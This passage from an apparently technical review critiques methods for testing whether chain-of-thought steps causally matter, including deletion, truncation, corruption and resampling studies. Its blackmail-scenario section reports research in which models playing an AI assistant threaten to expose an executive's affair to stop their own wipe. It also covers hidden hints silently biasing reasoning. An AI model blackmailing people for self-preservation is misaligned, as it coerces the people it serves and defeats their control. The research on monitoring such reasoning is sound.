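| Lead before patching | Neurons needed to flip the answer | Neurons that must stay unpatched to keep it | Disjoint flipping sets? | Disjoint supporting sets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 3.5 | 4 | 3 | No | Yes |

Here a supporting set is one that keeps the answer when the rest of the six are patched. The neurons do the same thing in both rows, but a larger lead removes the disjoint flipping sets and creates disjoint supporting sets. Yavuz found a pattern consistent with a larger lead removing disjoint flipping sets. Across the three models, such sets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the lead was below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 where it was larger, although the cut-off of 4 was chosen by looking at the data. The questions without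 disjoint flipping sets could even have more redundancy than those with them.

The joint effects are a more direct check, because hidden redundancy would make them larger than the sum of the single effects. In these groups they were roughly 80% of the sum, and only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons departed clearly from additivity. The chosen neurons therefore show no general sign of hidden redundancy.

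The way Yavuz chose the neurons limits that conclusion. Six had the largest measured single effects, and six had the largest gradient estimates among the rest. Both criteria tend to miss neurons that can fully replace one another. Conditional co-ablation would be a better way to find such neurons.

### When zeroing and resampling disagree

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows that whether a group of neurons appears to matter at all can depend on the replacement value. Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, and zeroing the same group reduced the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

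Resampling the same neurons' activations from other capital questions changed the lead by about 0%. The activations were nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. Zeroing such a neuron therefore changes its activation about 20 times as much as resampling does.

The two results are compatible. The model's preference depends on these neurons having roughly their usual activation, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular city. Zeroing alone might have led a researcher to conclude that they help the model recall that the capital of France is Paris, and resampling alone that they do nothing. In the two-step questions, by contrast, giving the neurons that Yavuz had selected by zeroing values from another question had about as much effect as setting them to zero.

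## Deleting, corrupting or truncating written steps

Researchers can test written reasoning much as they test circuits. They delete one step and keep the rest, insert an error into a step, or cut the chain short and make the model answer immediately. The simplest versions of these tests need only the text and the model's replies, so they also work on commercial models whose internals are secret.

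On the triangle chain, the tests give conflicting results for the same two derivations. Suppose the model wrote the rule R, then the derivation M, then the check K, and can add up the sides once it has them.

| Test | Text the model sees | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete M | R, K | 30 |
| Delete K | R, M | 30 |
| Cut after R | R | Wrong |
| Cut after M | R, M | 30 |
| Change 13 to 14 in M, then cut | R, altered M | 31 |
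| Change 13 to 14 in K, keep M | R, M, altered K | 30 or 31 |

Deletion makes M and K look equally unnecessary. Truncation makes M look essential and K look useless, but only because the model wrote M first. The result of corrupting a step depends on which of the two conflicting numbers the model uses.

### Truncation and inserted mistakes in 2023

Lanham and colleagues ran the truncation and error tests but did not try deleting single steps. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 chains per question, with an average of four sentences per chain. They then truncated each chain after each sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. The full chain changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three science tasks and more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems.

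For the error test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. Changing the 24% to 20% led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and it chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

Lanham and colleagues gave each test a score that is zero if the answer always matches the one from the full chain. Inserting mistakes scored higher than truncation on all eight tasks (0.52 versus 0.44 on algebra, 0.07 versus 0.02 on the easiest science questions). One likely reason is that truncation only removes text, while a mistake can mislead a model that did not need the text.

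Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had reached its conclusion before writing the rest of its chain of thought. But on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without one, so the question alone was enough. The larger model's ability to answer from the question alone may also explain why, on seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed its answers less often than those of a 13-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to find out how the model reached its answers.

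### How often deleting one step changes the answer

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty ran the deletion test on 16 models and up to six tasks, mostly with 133 to 500 questions per task. They split each response into sentences, deleted one at a time, and showed the model the question with the remaining sentences. The table gives, for some of the models, the share of deletions that changed the answer.

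| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

When single steps rarely matter, Basu and Chakraborty call the chain decorative if the whole chain adds little accuracy and scaffolding if it adds a lot. They attribute the high rates to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

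Some of the high rates are hard to believe. In a companion test, o4-mini saw the review and only one sentence of its reasoning, and its answer matched the original 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two options, "positive" and "negative", would have matched about half the time. The most likely explanation is that many of the altered runs returned no readable answer, which would also inflate the deletion rate. Elsewhere in the study, a faulty parser gave Claude Opus a rate of 73% on news topics, which fell to 3.5% after the parser was corrected.

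Zhai and colleagues also deleted single steps from written chains, but the answer rarely changed. Their highest rate across four models and two mathematics benchmarks was 8.9%. On GSM8K, none of 698 deletions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer, and 11 of 248 (4.4%) changed the answer of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it. For two larger distilled versions, Basu and Chakraborty report that deletions changed the answer 91% and 93% of the time.

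Zhai and colleagues often used steps longer than a sentence, but that should have raised their rates, if anything. For example, *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that 33% of a chain can be dropped when it is divided into paragraphs, and 51% when it is divided into sentences. Zhai and colleagues also used only chains that ended in the right answer, which might lower the rate, though hardly from 90% to 4%.

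The low rates are more believable but harder to interpret. For the review "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all pointed to "negative". Deleting any one step did not change the answer, and keeping only one step with the review also gave "negative". The answer may have come from the review alone, which stayed in the prompt, or each step may have supported it. Nikankin and colleagues also found that altering or removing a single step seldom had a meaningful effect, which they attribute to redundancy in the chains.

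### The argument from a thousand routes

Basu and Chakraborty expected this objection and tried to rule it out. If a model has $k$ independent routes to the answer, they argue, removing one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so at most $1/k$ of removals change the answer. On sentiment, 0.1% of removals changed GPT-5.4's answer, and they conclude that $k$ would have to be at least 1,000. They reject redundancy as an explanation because classifying a film review does not require that many routes.

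The inequality runs the other way. If $r$ is the share of removals that change the answer, then

$$r \le \frac{1}{k} \quad\text{means}\quad k \le \frac{1}{r}.$$

A rate of 0.1% therefore allows any number of routes up to 1,000, including two. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* states this upper limit correctly, as $k \le \lceil 1/\text{necessity} \rceil$, but in the next sentence treats it as a lower limit.

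The cap of $1/k$ is also the wrong quantity, because it describes the share of routes that a deletion disrupts. The answer changes only if the deletion leaves no complete route. In the chains below, L is a third derivation of 13 and R′ repeats the rule.

| Chain | Complete routes | Steps whose removal changes the answer | Rate | Cap of $1/k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, M | 1 | Both | 100% | 100% |
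| R, M, K | 2 | R | 33% | 50% |
| R, M, K, L | 3 | R | 25% | 33% |
| R, M, R′, K | At least 2 | None | 0% | 50% or less |
| Nine steps that every route needs, plus M and K | 2 | The nine | 82% | 50% |

Two complete routes with no steps in common are enough to bring the rate to zero. If the routes share steps, the rate can exceed the cap, as in the last row.

GPT-5.4 wrote about seven sentences per review, so 0.1% is roughly three changed answers in 3,000 deletions. This rate does not favour either of two explanations. Almost every chain may contain two complete routes to the answer, with about one in a thousand containing only one, or the model may ignore its chain and read the review. The second explanation is probably simpler for such an easy task.

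A second version of the argument uses information theory and defines a step as necessary if it provides information about the answer that the question and all the other steps do not. M provides no such information when K is present, so this measure misses redundant steps for the same reason.

One of Basu and Chakraborty's experiments fits redundancy fairly well. They wrote artificial reviews with either a single cue or conflicting ones, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. For three models they had classed as decorative, deleting a step changed the answer 3 to 18% of the time with a single cue and 28 to 35% with conflicting cues. They conclude that conflict makes models reason genuinely, but the models could be using their steps equally in both cases. If every step points to "negative", the remaining steps still support that answer after one is deleted, whereas with conflicting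 cues one deletion can change which answer the remaining steps support.

### The closing answer statement

Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 30", which the model can still copy after a researcher deletes an earlier step. Lanham and colleagues noticed that chains almost always state the answer near the end, so they avoided paraphrasing whole chains.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how much the closing answer statement affects a corruption test. Garcia split worked solutions to GSM8K problems into thirds and corrupted the steps in one third by changing numbers and swapping operations. Corrupting the final third lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. When Garcia removed only the closing answer statement, corrupting the final third lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points instead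 of 76. Without this second test, the usual interpretation would be that the important reasoning happens at the end.

A second experiment varied the steps and the closing line separately. The table shows how often the same model gave the right answer.

| | Right answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% | 2% |

Corrupting the steps barely mattered when the answer line was right. How often a model follows a wrong closing line depends on the model and mostly falls with size. Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in all 200 trials of one version of the test, while the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 1 of 100. The position of the wrong answer also matters. The 7-billion-parameter model followed it 59% of the time when it came at the end, but only 2% of the time when Garcia moved it to a heading above the question.

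When chains had no closing answer, accuracy was sensitive to corruption in a different part of the chain. In 60 artificial problems whose first steps defined quantities that later steps used, corrupting the first third of the chain cut Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%.

The model may still have used its steps while writing them. When Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after its first step, it already had the answer to fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually got right. A model may need its steps to work out an answer but copy the last line when given the finished text.

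The chains without a closing statement also look redundant. Qwen 2.5-3B scored 96% with the whole chain and 6% with only the question, a difference of 90 points. Corrupting the first, middle and final thirds separately lowered the score by about 2, 6 and 4 points, which add up to only 12. This compares corruption with removal, but the gap between 12 and 90 is large. The model could apparently compensate for damage to any one third, either by using the other steps or by doing the calculation itself.

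Garcia recommends three controls for corruption studies: testing the question alone, recording where the chain states the answer, and corrupting every region in turn. Basu and Chakraborty test questions without a chain, but they do not mention removing the conclusion from the remaining text when they describe the deletion test. If the conclusion stayed in, some of their low rates may reflect the model copying it.

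### The reasoning horizon

A yes-or-no record of changed answers misses smaller effects. Ye, Loffgren and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, therefore measure how far the right answer's lead over the best wrong one falls. If $L$ is that lead in logits, their score is

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupt}}}{|L_{\text{clean}}|}.$$

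If corruption reduces the lead from 8 logits to 2, the score is 75. A negative score means the lead grew. Both leads are also divided by a constant to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the formula.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, logical deduction and GSM8K, with 100 problems per task. In each chain they corrupted one step and deleted everything after it. On GSM8K the average scores were about 97 for Llama, 96 for DeepSeek and 61 for Gemma. On logical deduction Gemma scored −52 despite answering 99% of the questions correctly. They conclude that Gemma's reasoning interfered with an answer it had already worked out.

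Their "reasoning horizon" is the step, other than the first, with the highest average score. They place it 70 to 85% of the way through the chain and suggest that the text after it contributes little. But the horizons and chain lengths they list give positions from 63 to 100%, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall within their range. In two of the nine, the horizon is the last step, so no text follows it.

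The more serious problem is that corrupting a later step leaves more of the chain intact. If a researcher corrupts M and cuts the rest, the model has no good source for the 13, but if the researcher corrupts K instead, M is still there. K's low score then shows that M was enough, though K could still have been useful. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations and suggest replacing the corrupted step without cutting the text that follows.

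### The commitment boundary

Truncating a chain without corrupting it shows more directly when a model has enough text to answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains from three models after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. They excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which removes one difficulty with Lanham and colleagues' easy questions.

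Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Its position depended mainly on the model. It came 13 to 23% of the way through Gemma's chains and 43 to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's. They call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

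To check this, they took gpt-oss-20b's chains for a set of harder problems and changed some of the numbers by up to 5. In one condition, they changed numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer survives, early text altered and rest deleted | Answer survives, only late text altered |
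|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early text clearly matters more, but the late text also has an effect. The intact early text alone was enough to produce the answer in every chain they kept, yet heavily corrupting the late text changed the answer in 28% of runs. Some of this may be the effect Garcia found, since late text often restates the answer.

The comparison is also uneven because, when the early text was corrupt, the model had no late text from which to recover. Scalena and colleagues do not report a test that corrupts the early text and keeps the late text intact, which would show whether the later checks can recover the answer. They do caution that the late text may have uses that forced answers don't reveal.

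A sentence at which confidence jumps also may not be necessary. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes cases in which a chain is cut just before a large jump and the model can still work out the same answer from what remains.

### How much of the end can go

Zhai and colleagues turn truncation into a single number for each chain that reaches the right answer. If the chain has $N$ steps and the first $k^*$ are the shortest opening from which the model gives the right answer when forced, the trailing redundancy ratio is

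$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

In one chain about the domain of $\log x^2$, the first of 86 steps was enough, so $\rho$ is 98.8%. In a base-conversion problem, the model needed all 45 steps, so $\rho$ is zero.

Across 1,880 correct chains from four models, the average ratio for each model-benchmark combination was between 61 and 93%. The median opening was a single step in six of the eight combinations. The ratio fell on harder problems but was still 46 to 85% at the hardest level.

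However, $k^*$ starts at 1, so a problem that the model could solve from the question alone also counts as needing one step. The high ratios therefore reflect both late steps that repeat earlier ones and questions that needed little written reasoning. The second may matter a lot, because for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on competition mathematics, $\rho$ was 91% when the model read its own openings and 31% when another model, GPT-4o mini, read them. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is unusually good at reading its own style. It may also be better than GPT-4o mini at solving the problem from very little text.

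Their most direct evidence of redundancy comes from keeping other parts of the chain. A reader given only the last 5% of QwQ-32B's chains found the right answer every time, and the opening step was usually enough for QwQ-32B itself. The beginning and the end could therefore each support the answer. But the end usually states the answer, so the reader may again be copying it.

Zhai and colleagues also try to prove that rewarding only correct answers makes endless reasoning optimal, but their argument shows only that such a reward gives the model no reason to leave out extra checks. In their setup, each attempt at progress succeeds with probability $p$ and a problem needs $K$ successes. They claim that every optimal strategy takes infinitely long on average. A model that stops after its $K$th success is a counterexample, because it always gets the answer right and needs only $K/p$ attempts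 on average, or six if $K$ is 3 and $p$ is one half.

### When a late check matters

A step is decorative if changing it would not affect the answer even when other steps fail. It is redundant if it can support the answer but something else already does. Deleting one step at a time gives both kinds a score of zero.

Checking a sum has no effect on the result if the sum was right. In the triangle chain, K doesn't affect the answer when M correctly gives 13, but it determines the answer when M gives 14. The table compares a model that ignores K with one that uses it to correct M.

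| Text | Model that ignores K | Model that uses K as a check |
|---|---|---|
| M correct, K present | 30 | 30 |
| M correct, K deleted | 30 | 30 |
| M gives 14, K present | 31 | 30 |
| M gives 14, K deleted | 31 | 31 |

The usual deletion test compares the first two rows, where the models behave identically. They differ in the third row, so a researcher has to damage M first and then check whether removing K changes the answer. This is the written equivalent of conditional co-ablation. The True-Thinking Score, as *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes it, similarly averages a step's effect over intact and altered contexts.

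The test needs two of Garcia's precautions. First, the model must fail without the chain, or the question itself is a third source of the answer. Second, the researcher must remove every later statement of the 13 or the 30, or the model can copy one of them even after both M and K are removed.

Changing lines M and K together gives a further check. If both lines are changed to say 14 and the model answers 31, its answer depends on the pair, even though deleting either line alone didn't change it. If the model still answers 30, it may not be using either line, or it may have corrected the wrong value.

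A positive result shows that K can take over when M fails, but not that the model used K when it first wrote 30. A negative result is inconclusive too, because a third derivation could be hiding K's effect. The result also depends on whether the model has to answer at once or may keep writing, since a model that keeps writing may write the deleted step again. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a logical expression that a strong model evaluates correctly when it resumes from any step of its chain.

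## Resampling when the model restates a removed step

If a researcher deletes the derivation M from a finished chain of reasoning about the triangle, the model can still copy the result, 13, from later lines. Resampling removes those lines too. The researcher has the model continue many times from just before M and compares the final answers with those from continuations that kept M. However, the model may write M again when it continues.

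Deletion therefore tests whether the rest of the finished text is enough to produce the answer, while resampling tests whether writing M at that point changed the conclusion the model reached.

### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan and colleagues applied resampling to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75% of the time, because they could not measure a sentence's effect on the answer if the answer never changed. For each problem, they took one chain that ended in the right answer and one that ended in a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences. From the start of each sentence, the model generated 100 rollouts, which are complete continuations ending in an answer.

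Let $S_i$ be the original sentence at position $i$ and $T_i$ the sentence that a rollout puts in its place. If $A_{S_i}$ is the final answer in rollouts that keep $S_i$, and $A'_{S_i}$ is the final answer in rollouts that start just before it, the counterfactual importance is

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right].$$

The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ keeps only rollouts whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. Bogdan and colleagues compared sentences using an embedding model, which converts them into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. They counted two sentences as different if their cosine similarity, a measure of how closely the lists align, was below 0.8.

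Without this condition, rollouts that immediately repeat M would shrink the measured effect. If 40 of 100 rollouts do this, their answers should look like those of the rollouts that kept M, so the measured change in any answer's probability is only 60% of the change caused by a real replacement.

Selecting rollouts by their next sentence does not bias the comparison. The text before that sentence is the same in every rollout, so the next sentence varies only because of random sampling. The model continues from the text alone, so a sentence has the same effect whether the model wrote it or a researcher inserted it.

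### Plans score higher than calculations

Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences into eight types. Plans ("I'll solve this by applying the area formula") and expressions of doubt ("Wait, I made a mistake earlier") had higher counterfactual importance than recalled facts and calculations. They found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Forcing the model to answer after each sentence gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately. But if an earlier plan had already led to that calculation, the model would probably have done it anyway, so resampling attributes the effect to the plan.

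In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts from the rule that each base-16 digit takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 needs only three, so the right answer is 19. In sentence 13, the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The share of rollouts that reach 19 declines over sentences 6 to 12 and rises sharply at sentence 13. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this rise, because the model has decided to convert the number but does not yet have the result.

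A low score for a calculation can mean that the answer does not depend on it, or that the model reliably does the calculation whatever it writes first. The second explanation is plausible because resampled calculations differed in meaning from the originals less often than resampled plans or expressions of doubt did. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not fully handle sentences that any of several independent causes could produce.

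KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, and it can rise just because probability moved between two irrelevant answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures a step's advantage, which is the probability of reaching the chain's final answer with the step in place minus the probability just before it. In one geometry chain, two steps suggest that there may be a mistake. The first had no effect, while the second, where the model finds a sign error in one point's coordinates, raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. Such steps are rare. In one test set, 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. A step the model would have written anyway has an advantage of zero, even if the answer logically requires it.

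### When the removed idea comes back

Counterfactual importance checks only the sentence that directly replaces $S_i$. If the model writes something else there and restates the idea three sentences later, the rollout still counts as one without it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore also require that the idea never reappear. They call the result counterfactual++ importance:

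$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\right].$$

Suppose 95 of 100 rollouts reach 30 when M is in place. The researcher then resamples from just before M. Of the new rollouts, 40 write M at once, and 38 of these reach 30. Another 50 write M later, and 48 of these reach 30. The remaining 10 never write M, and 2 of these reach 30.

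| Rollouts counted | Number that reach 30 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 88 (88%) | 0.04 |
| The 60 that do not write M at once | 50 (83%) | 0.09 |
| The 10 that never write M | 2 (20%) | 1.91 |

The second row gives M's counterfactual importance, and the third gives its counterfactual++ importance. The counterfactual score is about a twentieth of the counterfactual++ score because the model restates M in most of the second row's rollouts.

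Macar and colleagues also count how many interventions it takes to get rid of an idea, which they call its resilience:

1. Resample from the position of the original sentence.
2. Find the new sentence most similar to the original.
3. If it is similar enough to count as the same idea, add one to the score and resample from that sentence's position.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of attempts.

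If an idea returns with the same probability $q$ on each attempt, and the number of attempts is unlimited, its average resilience score is $q/(1-q)$. M came back in 90 of 100 rollouts, so its resilience would be about 9. An idea that returns half the time scores 1 on average, and one that returns 80% of the time scores 4.

*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a related experiment on ten questions. It corrupts a step, lets the model rewrite everything after it, and gives the step a high score if the answer repeatedly fails. The average score rose from 0.41 before pruning to 0.88 for the steps that remained afterward. Redundancy would produce such a rise, because a step matters more once its substitutes are gone. But removing the lowest-scoring steps would also raise the average, even if no other score changed.

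### The blackmail scenario

Macar and colleagues used both measures to study why models resort to blackmail in a fictional scenario. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant at a consulting firm, and learns from company emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe. For each of four models, including versions of Qwen and DeepSeek-R1, the researchers took 20 chains that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

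Ordinary counterfactual importance was nearly uniform across sentence types, so it did not indicate what drove the blackmail. Counterfactual++ importance was higher for sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle a threat. Macar and colleagues report that key planning statements were hard to remove but had large effects once removed.

Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting about one to four interventions. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all rollouts ended in blackmail, a divergence of that size would mean the blackmail rate changed by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Two sets of 100 rollouts with the same 50% rate would have an average divergence of about 0.01 by chance alone.

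Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements probably rationalise the decision more than they cause it. They do not treat this as definitive evidence about self-preservation, because they measured only text and the model's internal reasons could differ. The emails about the wipe also stay in the prompt, so the model can respond to the threat without stating that it wants to survive.

In a further test of the conclusion, inserting self-preservation statements into the chains had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. This is evidence that such statements do not strongly push the model towards blackmail. It does not rule out redundancy, since one more reason may add little to a chain that already contains enough.

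### How filtering can create an effect

Selecting rollouts by their next sentence works like random assignment, but selecting them by everything that follows does not, because later text depends on decisions the model has made along the way. An idea can be absent because of those decisions.

For example, suppose the model decides on blackmail in 50 of 100 rollouts, then writes out a plan in 45 of them. It never writes the plan in the other 50 rollouts. Suppose also that the plan has no effect, so inserting it leaves the blackmail rate at 50%. Of the 55 rollouts without a plan, only 5 end in blackmail, or 9%. The plan then has a counterfactual++ importance of 0.39 despite having no effect.

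This is a serious problem for the planning result, because a model that sends a threatening email has usually planned it in writing. The self-preservation result is less vulnerable. If models that blackmail also tended to write more about survival, the filter would make statements about survival look more important, but those statements scored close to zero.

The resilience procedure can provide a better comparison. It keeps the text before the point where an idea returns and resamples only from there. In the example, the 45 rollouts about to state the plan would continue with some other sentence. The model has already settled on blackmail in those rollouts, so the rate would stay at 50% and the plan would correctly score zero. Macar and colleagues use this procedure to identify rollouts without the idea, but their formula specifies only which rollouts count, not how to obtain them. Discarding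 every rollout that contains the idea can give a different score from replacing each restatement. Researchers also reintroduce selection if they drop the cases in which the idea still returns after the maximum number of attempts.

### What counts as the same idea

Macar and colleagues treat two sentences as different in meaning if their similarity is below the median. About half of the comparisons used to set the threshold therefore count as different, regardless of how many of the model's new sentences paraphrase the original. Similarity scores may also miss small but decisive changes. For example, a sentence that gives the hypotenuse as 14 could score as almost identical to one that gives it as 13, even though it leads to a different answer.

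The filter is more likely to wrongly discard long rollouts because it checks every later sentence. If each of 100 unrelated sentences had a 1% chance of looking like the removed one, the filter would discard 63% of rollouts that never restated the idea. The remaining rollouts would tend to be short, and short rollouts may end in different answers for reasons unrelated to the removed step.

The threshold also determines whether a substitute argument can hide a step's effect. Suppose nine of the ten rollouts without M write the check K instead and reach 30. M's counterfactual++ importance then falls from 1.91 to 0.02. If the threshold is loose enough to treat K as a restatement of M, the filter also discards those nine rollouts, and the score measures the loss of both derivations, as in a joint ablation, rather than the loss of M alone.

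A researcher could make the choice explicit by excluding every rollout in which the model states that the third side is 13, however the model derives it. But this might leave few rollouts. With only the ten in the table, a success rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 51%. Bogdan and colleagues warn that even their simpler measure becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts have a different replacement.

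### Handwritten and model-written replacements

Researchers can also replace a sentence with one they choose. Macar and colleagues call a replacement on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. They tried to deter blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were written by hand, or taken from another model or from the same model in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

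Off-policy insertions mostly changed the blackmail rate very little, while on-policy insertions had larger effects and some eliminated blackmail. Macar and colleagues found similar results in a whistleblowing scenario and when they inserted sentences at random positions in the blackmail chains.

The immediate effects on the text were less consistent. The table shows how often the model ignored an inserted sentence and how often it substantially changed its approach. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the sentence but continued with the same approach.

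| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: changed approach | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: changed approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| On-policy | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less often than handwritten ones, but it changed its approach only slightly more often. In mathematics, it ignored on-policy sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. On-policy sentences may also be more specific to the situation. One handwritten insertion was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", while an on-policy one, "However, that's speculative", responded directly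 to an idea for stopping the wipe. Some of the difference may come from the sentences' meaning rather than their source.

Macar and colleagues suggest in slides from 2026 that models overwrite off-policy text because it seems foreign ("not me") or "not relevant". *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the first explanation. The researchers warned four models that their reasoning might have been altered and asked whether it had been. Accuracy was generally only modestly above chance, even when the whole chain had been replaced with another model's. The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own chains than to other models' chains.

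On one set of questions, models told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step located it 42.5 to 89.5% of the time, compared with low single-digit percentages for a deleted or paraphrased step. A model might still react to foreign text without being able to report it. Errors are easier to notice. For example, in *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), a model openly corrected an inserted arithmetic error in 73% of 60 continuations.

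On-policy replacement can test only alternatives that the model would write. If the model almost always derives 13 at a certain point, natural rollouts may never give 14 or skip the derivation. To learn what such a step does, a researcher has to edit the text and accept that the model may correct the edit.

### Influence spread over many sentences

Even when the model restates nothing, one sentence can have a small effect because many sentences push the model in the same direction. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the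 first sentence of the chain after it, and generated 100 rollouts. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The share of rollouts with the hinted answer usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues added sentences. No single sentence accounted for most of the change. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was also 30% less common when the model had seen the hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices as the model reasons.

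The result differs when the hint stays in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the final answer in 58% of responses without a hint, but in only 15% of responses with one. In the paper's example, the hint had fixed the answer almost from the beginning, so resampling could change very little. The two experiments are compatible because sentences that can steer the model without the hint may have no measurable effect when the hint is present and already steers it.

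### Cost and cheaper estimates

Scoring every sentence in a 144-sentence chain takes about 14,400 rollouts, at 100 per sentence. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs. In a study of how a model assesses job applicants, they resampled only once from each sentence. They generated 500 chains for each version of a CV, grouped similar sentences, and averaged their effects on the decision to interview. This gives reliable averages for common kinds of sentence but provides little information about a particular sentence in a particular chain.

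*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) hides parts of a finished chain, runs the model over the remaining text, and measures how this changes the probability of the later parts. It needs no rollouts, and it can use the results of hiding several parts together, which single-sentence resampling can't. But the chain stays fixed, so the method does not show what the model would have written instead.

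Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, take even less compute. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to predict which steps a search had kept when looking for a small set that still led to the right answer. The probes were at least 80% accurate, while a strong language model that read only the text reached at most 60%, and guessing would have given 50%. The activations came from the step and the text before it, so the prediction did not depend on how the model later used the step. Scalena and colleagues built a related probe to predict, as the model writes, whether it has no answer yet, a provisional one or its final one.

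Neither of these probes predicts resampling importance. Nikankin and colleagues also cut each chain to the shortest prefix that was enough for the answer, partly to avoid chains with several redundant routes. They then removed steps cumulatively, so their search could still drop one of two interchangeable derivations and keep the other.

*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict resampling importance and reports that they cut the computation needed to estimate it by many orders of magnitude. It suggests that because activations can predict these scores, the scores reflect real properties of the model's computation. However, a probe can also learn a measure's systematic errors. If resampling gives M a low score whenever the model is likely to restate M, a probe that predicts the scores perfectly will also give M a low score.

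## Steps the model can recompute without writing them

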